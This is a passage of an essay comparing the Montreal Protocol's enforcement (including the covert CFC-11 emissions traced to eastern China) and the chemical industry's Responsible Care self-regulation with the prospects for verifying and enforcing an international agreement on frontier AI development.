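Money was another reason. Developing countries pointed out that industrialised countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs, and they didn't want to pay for a problem they had hardly caused. The treaty gave them an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members set up a fund to help them switch away from CFCs. DuPont and its competitors did fairly well from this bargain, because governments rejected a rule that would have forced the companies to license their technology.

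The last tool was a procedure for members that break the rules. A country can report itself, or another member can report it, and a committee of ten members looks for a remedy. The members usually begin with advice and money, but they can also suspend a country's trading rights under the treaty. For example, Russia admitted in 1995 it would miss the coming deadline. The other members restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals, foreign donors helped pay to close its factories, and Russia ended production in 2000.

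Governments also went further than DuPont wanted. In 1990 Congress taxed the extra profits that producers would make as CFCs became scarce, and limited some of the substitutes that DuPont planned to sell. This precedent is relevant to the worry that AI companies will write their own rules, because DuPont's support made regulation easier to pass without giving the company control over later rules.

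### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The treaty's most serious known breach involved CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to make foam. Members had to end production by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but the amount in the air should have fallen faster as less remained to leak. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the decline instead slowed by about half after 2012.

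A change in air circulation could have caused some of this, so they looked for other signs of a new source:

- The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, which pointed to emissions in the north.
- At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall together with other industrial chemicals. It had not done so before 2012.
- Weather models traced the more polluted air back to eastern Asia.

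Estimated emissions of CFC-11 rose about 25%, from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016. Changes in the atmosphere might account for up to half of that increase. Demolished buildings and accidental production didn't seem able to explain the rest, so secret production was the remaining explanation.

Other scientists used stations in South Korea and Japan to narrow down the location, as they describe in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. They found that emissions from eastern China, mostly from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces, were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before, which is roughly half of the global increase. A 2018 investigation by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers, according to the group's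 *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*.

China told treaty meetings in 2018 and 2019 that its factory inspectors had found banned substances, but in far smaller amounts than air measurements implied. It also reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production sites, according to idw, a science news service. Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes. NOAA (2021), the US agency that runs many of the monitoring sites, described this as a return to the level before 2012.

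Some of the damage remained. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) estimate in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* that products and equipment in eastern China held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013, much of which could still leak. But they think the world has probably avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

In an article from CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, Montzka called the episode "a major test of the Montreal Protocol" and said the protocol appeared to have passed. That seems right, but a breach of an AI treaty would be a harder test. The offenders seem to have been private firms saving money on foam, and the Chinese government had little reason to protect them once foreign scientists had published the evidence. The other members don't appear to have needed trade penalties. Enforcement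 would have been much harder if the Chinese government had wanted the CFC-11.

Atmospheric measurements can't settle every case either. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region was still releasing about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-depleting chemical, more than a decade after members had to end the uses that let it escape into the air. The treaty still allows factories to use it as an ingredient for other chemicals, so some of these emissions may be leaks from legal production. Inspectors would have to visit the factories to distinguish such leaks from violations, because measurements of the air can't.

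### Responsible Care

The chemical industry also tried to police itself. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole industry's reputation suffered. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, responded with a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care and required its members to take part.

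King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes how the programme worked in the 1990s. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" without specifying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each year the company graded its own progress and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

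To find out whether this worked, King and Lenox collected data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. American plants above a certain size had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. Adding up the pounds would have been misleading, since some of these chemicals are far more dangerous than others. So King and Lenox gave each chemical c a weight w, and measured a plant's pollution as

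E = the sum of w × e over all chemicals,

where e is the number of pounds released. The weight is 1 divided by the size of spill that the law treats as an emergency. For arsenic that is one pound and for isopropyl alcohol it is 5,000 pounds, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

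Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but there was still no sign of a benefit. This adjusted test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

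Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that membership could act as a "smoke screen" that makes it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones. But the programme seems to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began.

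Toxic emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed the decline mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Later research found a worse result for pollution and a much better one for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by 69.3%, or about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, though a different method gave a reduction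 about a fifth as large.

Both results could be correct. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, whereas pollution mostly harms people downwind. A voluntary programme can help a company do things that are already in its interest, such as learning from a competitor how to prevent explosions. If AI companies are similar, voluntary standards should work better for protecting model weights from thieves than for slowing AI development.

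### Adding outside auditors

By 2002 the industry was promising stronger self-regulation. It replaced its old codes with a management system, and from 2005 every member had to have an independent auditor certify that system. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise.

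The evidence since then is less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

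A likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution but didn't require it to pollute less. In the deterrence condition p × F > G, the audits raised p, the chance of catching a company without the right procedures, but did little to change F, the penalty for a company that had the procedures and a dirty plant. The White House accord has the same weakness. Its auditors will assess each AI company's controls, but the accord sets no limit on the risk that remains.

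King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry runs to inspect its own plants. The institute twice passed its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", because a trade association is too close to its members and lacks the legal power to penalize them. Embedded evaluators could provide the information for such a system in AI, if a regulator could act on their reports.

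### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some of the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol also hold for AI. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated CFC production, and there are not many more frontier AI developers. DuPont helped build the system for reporting production and lent its scientists to the research. AI developers could similarly supply logs, tests and engineers. The threat of a strict national law pushed DuPont towards a treaty, so the bills now before Congress might make an international agreement more attractive to AI companies.

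But having only a few large producers helps enforcement less than it seems to. The CFC-11 breach apparently came from obscure factories and foam makers, long after the big producers had left the market. Similarly, as algorithms improve, more groups will be able to break an AI agreement.

AI developers also have no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. A ban on CFCs created a market for a more expensive product that DuPont was good at making. A pause would at best help developers less, by keeping their existing models current for longer and saving them the cost of training new ones. But Anthropic's shareholders are paying for models that don't exist yet. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that the economics would be less favourable than those of the CFC ban even for climate policy, because the costs of cutting emissions would fall on a few industries that had much to lose.

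Violations of an AI agreement would also be harder to detect. CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for decades and spreads around the world, so an observatory in Hawaii can detect emissions from a secret factory in China without anyone's permission. A training run leaves no comparable trace, and the most promising methods of verifying a pause need equipment at the data centre. Violations would also need to be detected faster. More than five years passed before the first rise in CFC-11 emissions was reported, which the ozone layer could tolerate. For AI, a five-year delay would be several times longer than the American lead over China.

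The largest difference between refrigerants and AI is probably military. No government believed it would lose a war by giving up a refrigerant, so the gain G from staying outside the treaty was small enough for trade restrictions and a modest fund to outweigh it. Restrictions on AI chips might well persuade a middle-sized country to join an AI agreement. But for the United States or China, G could include military superiority over the other, and losing trade with every other country might not outweigh that.
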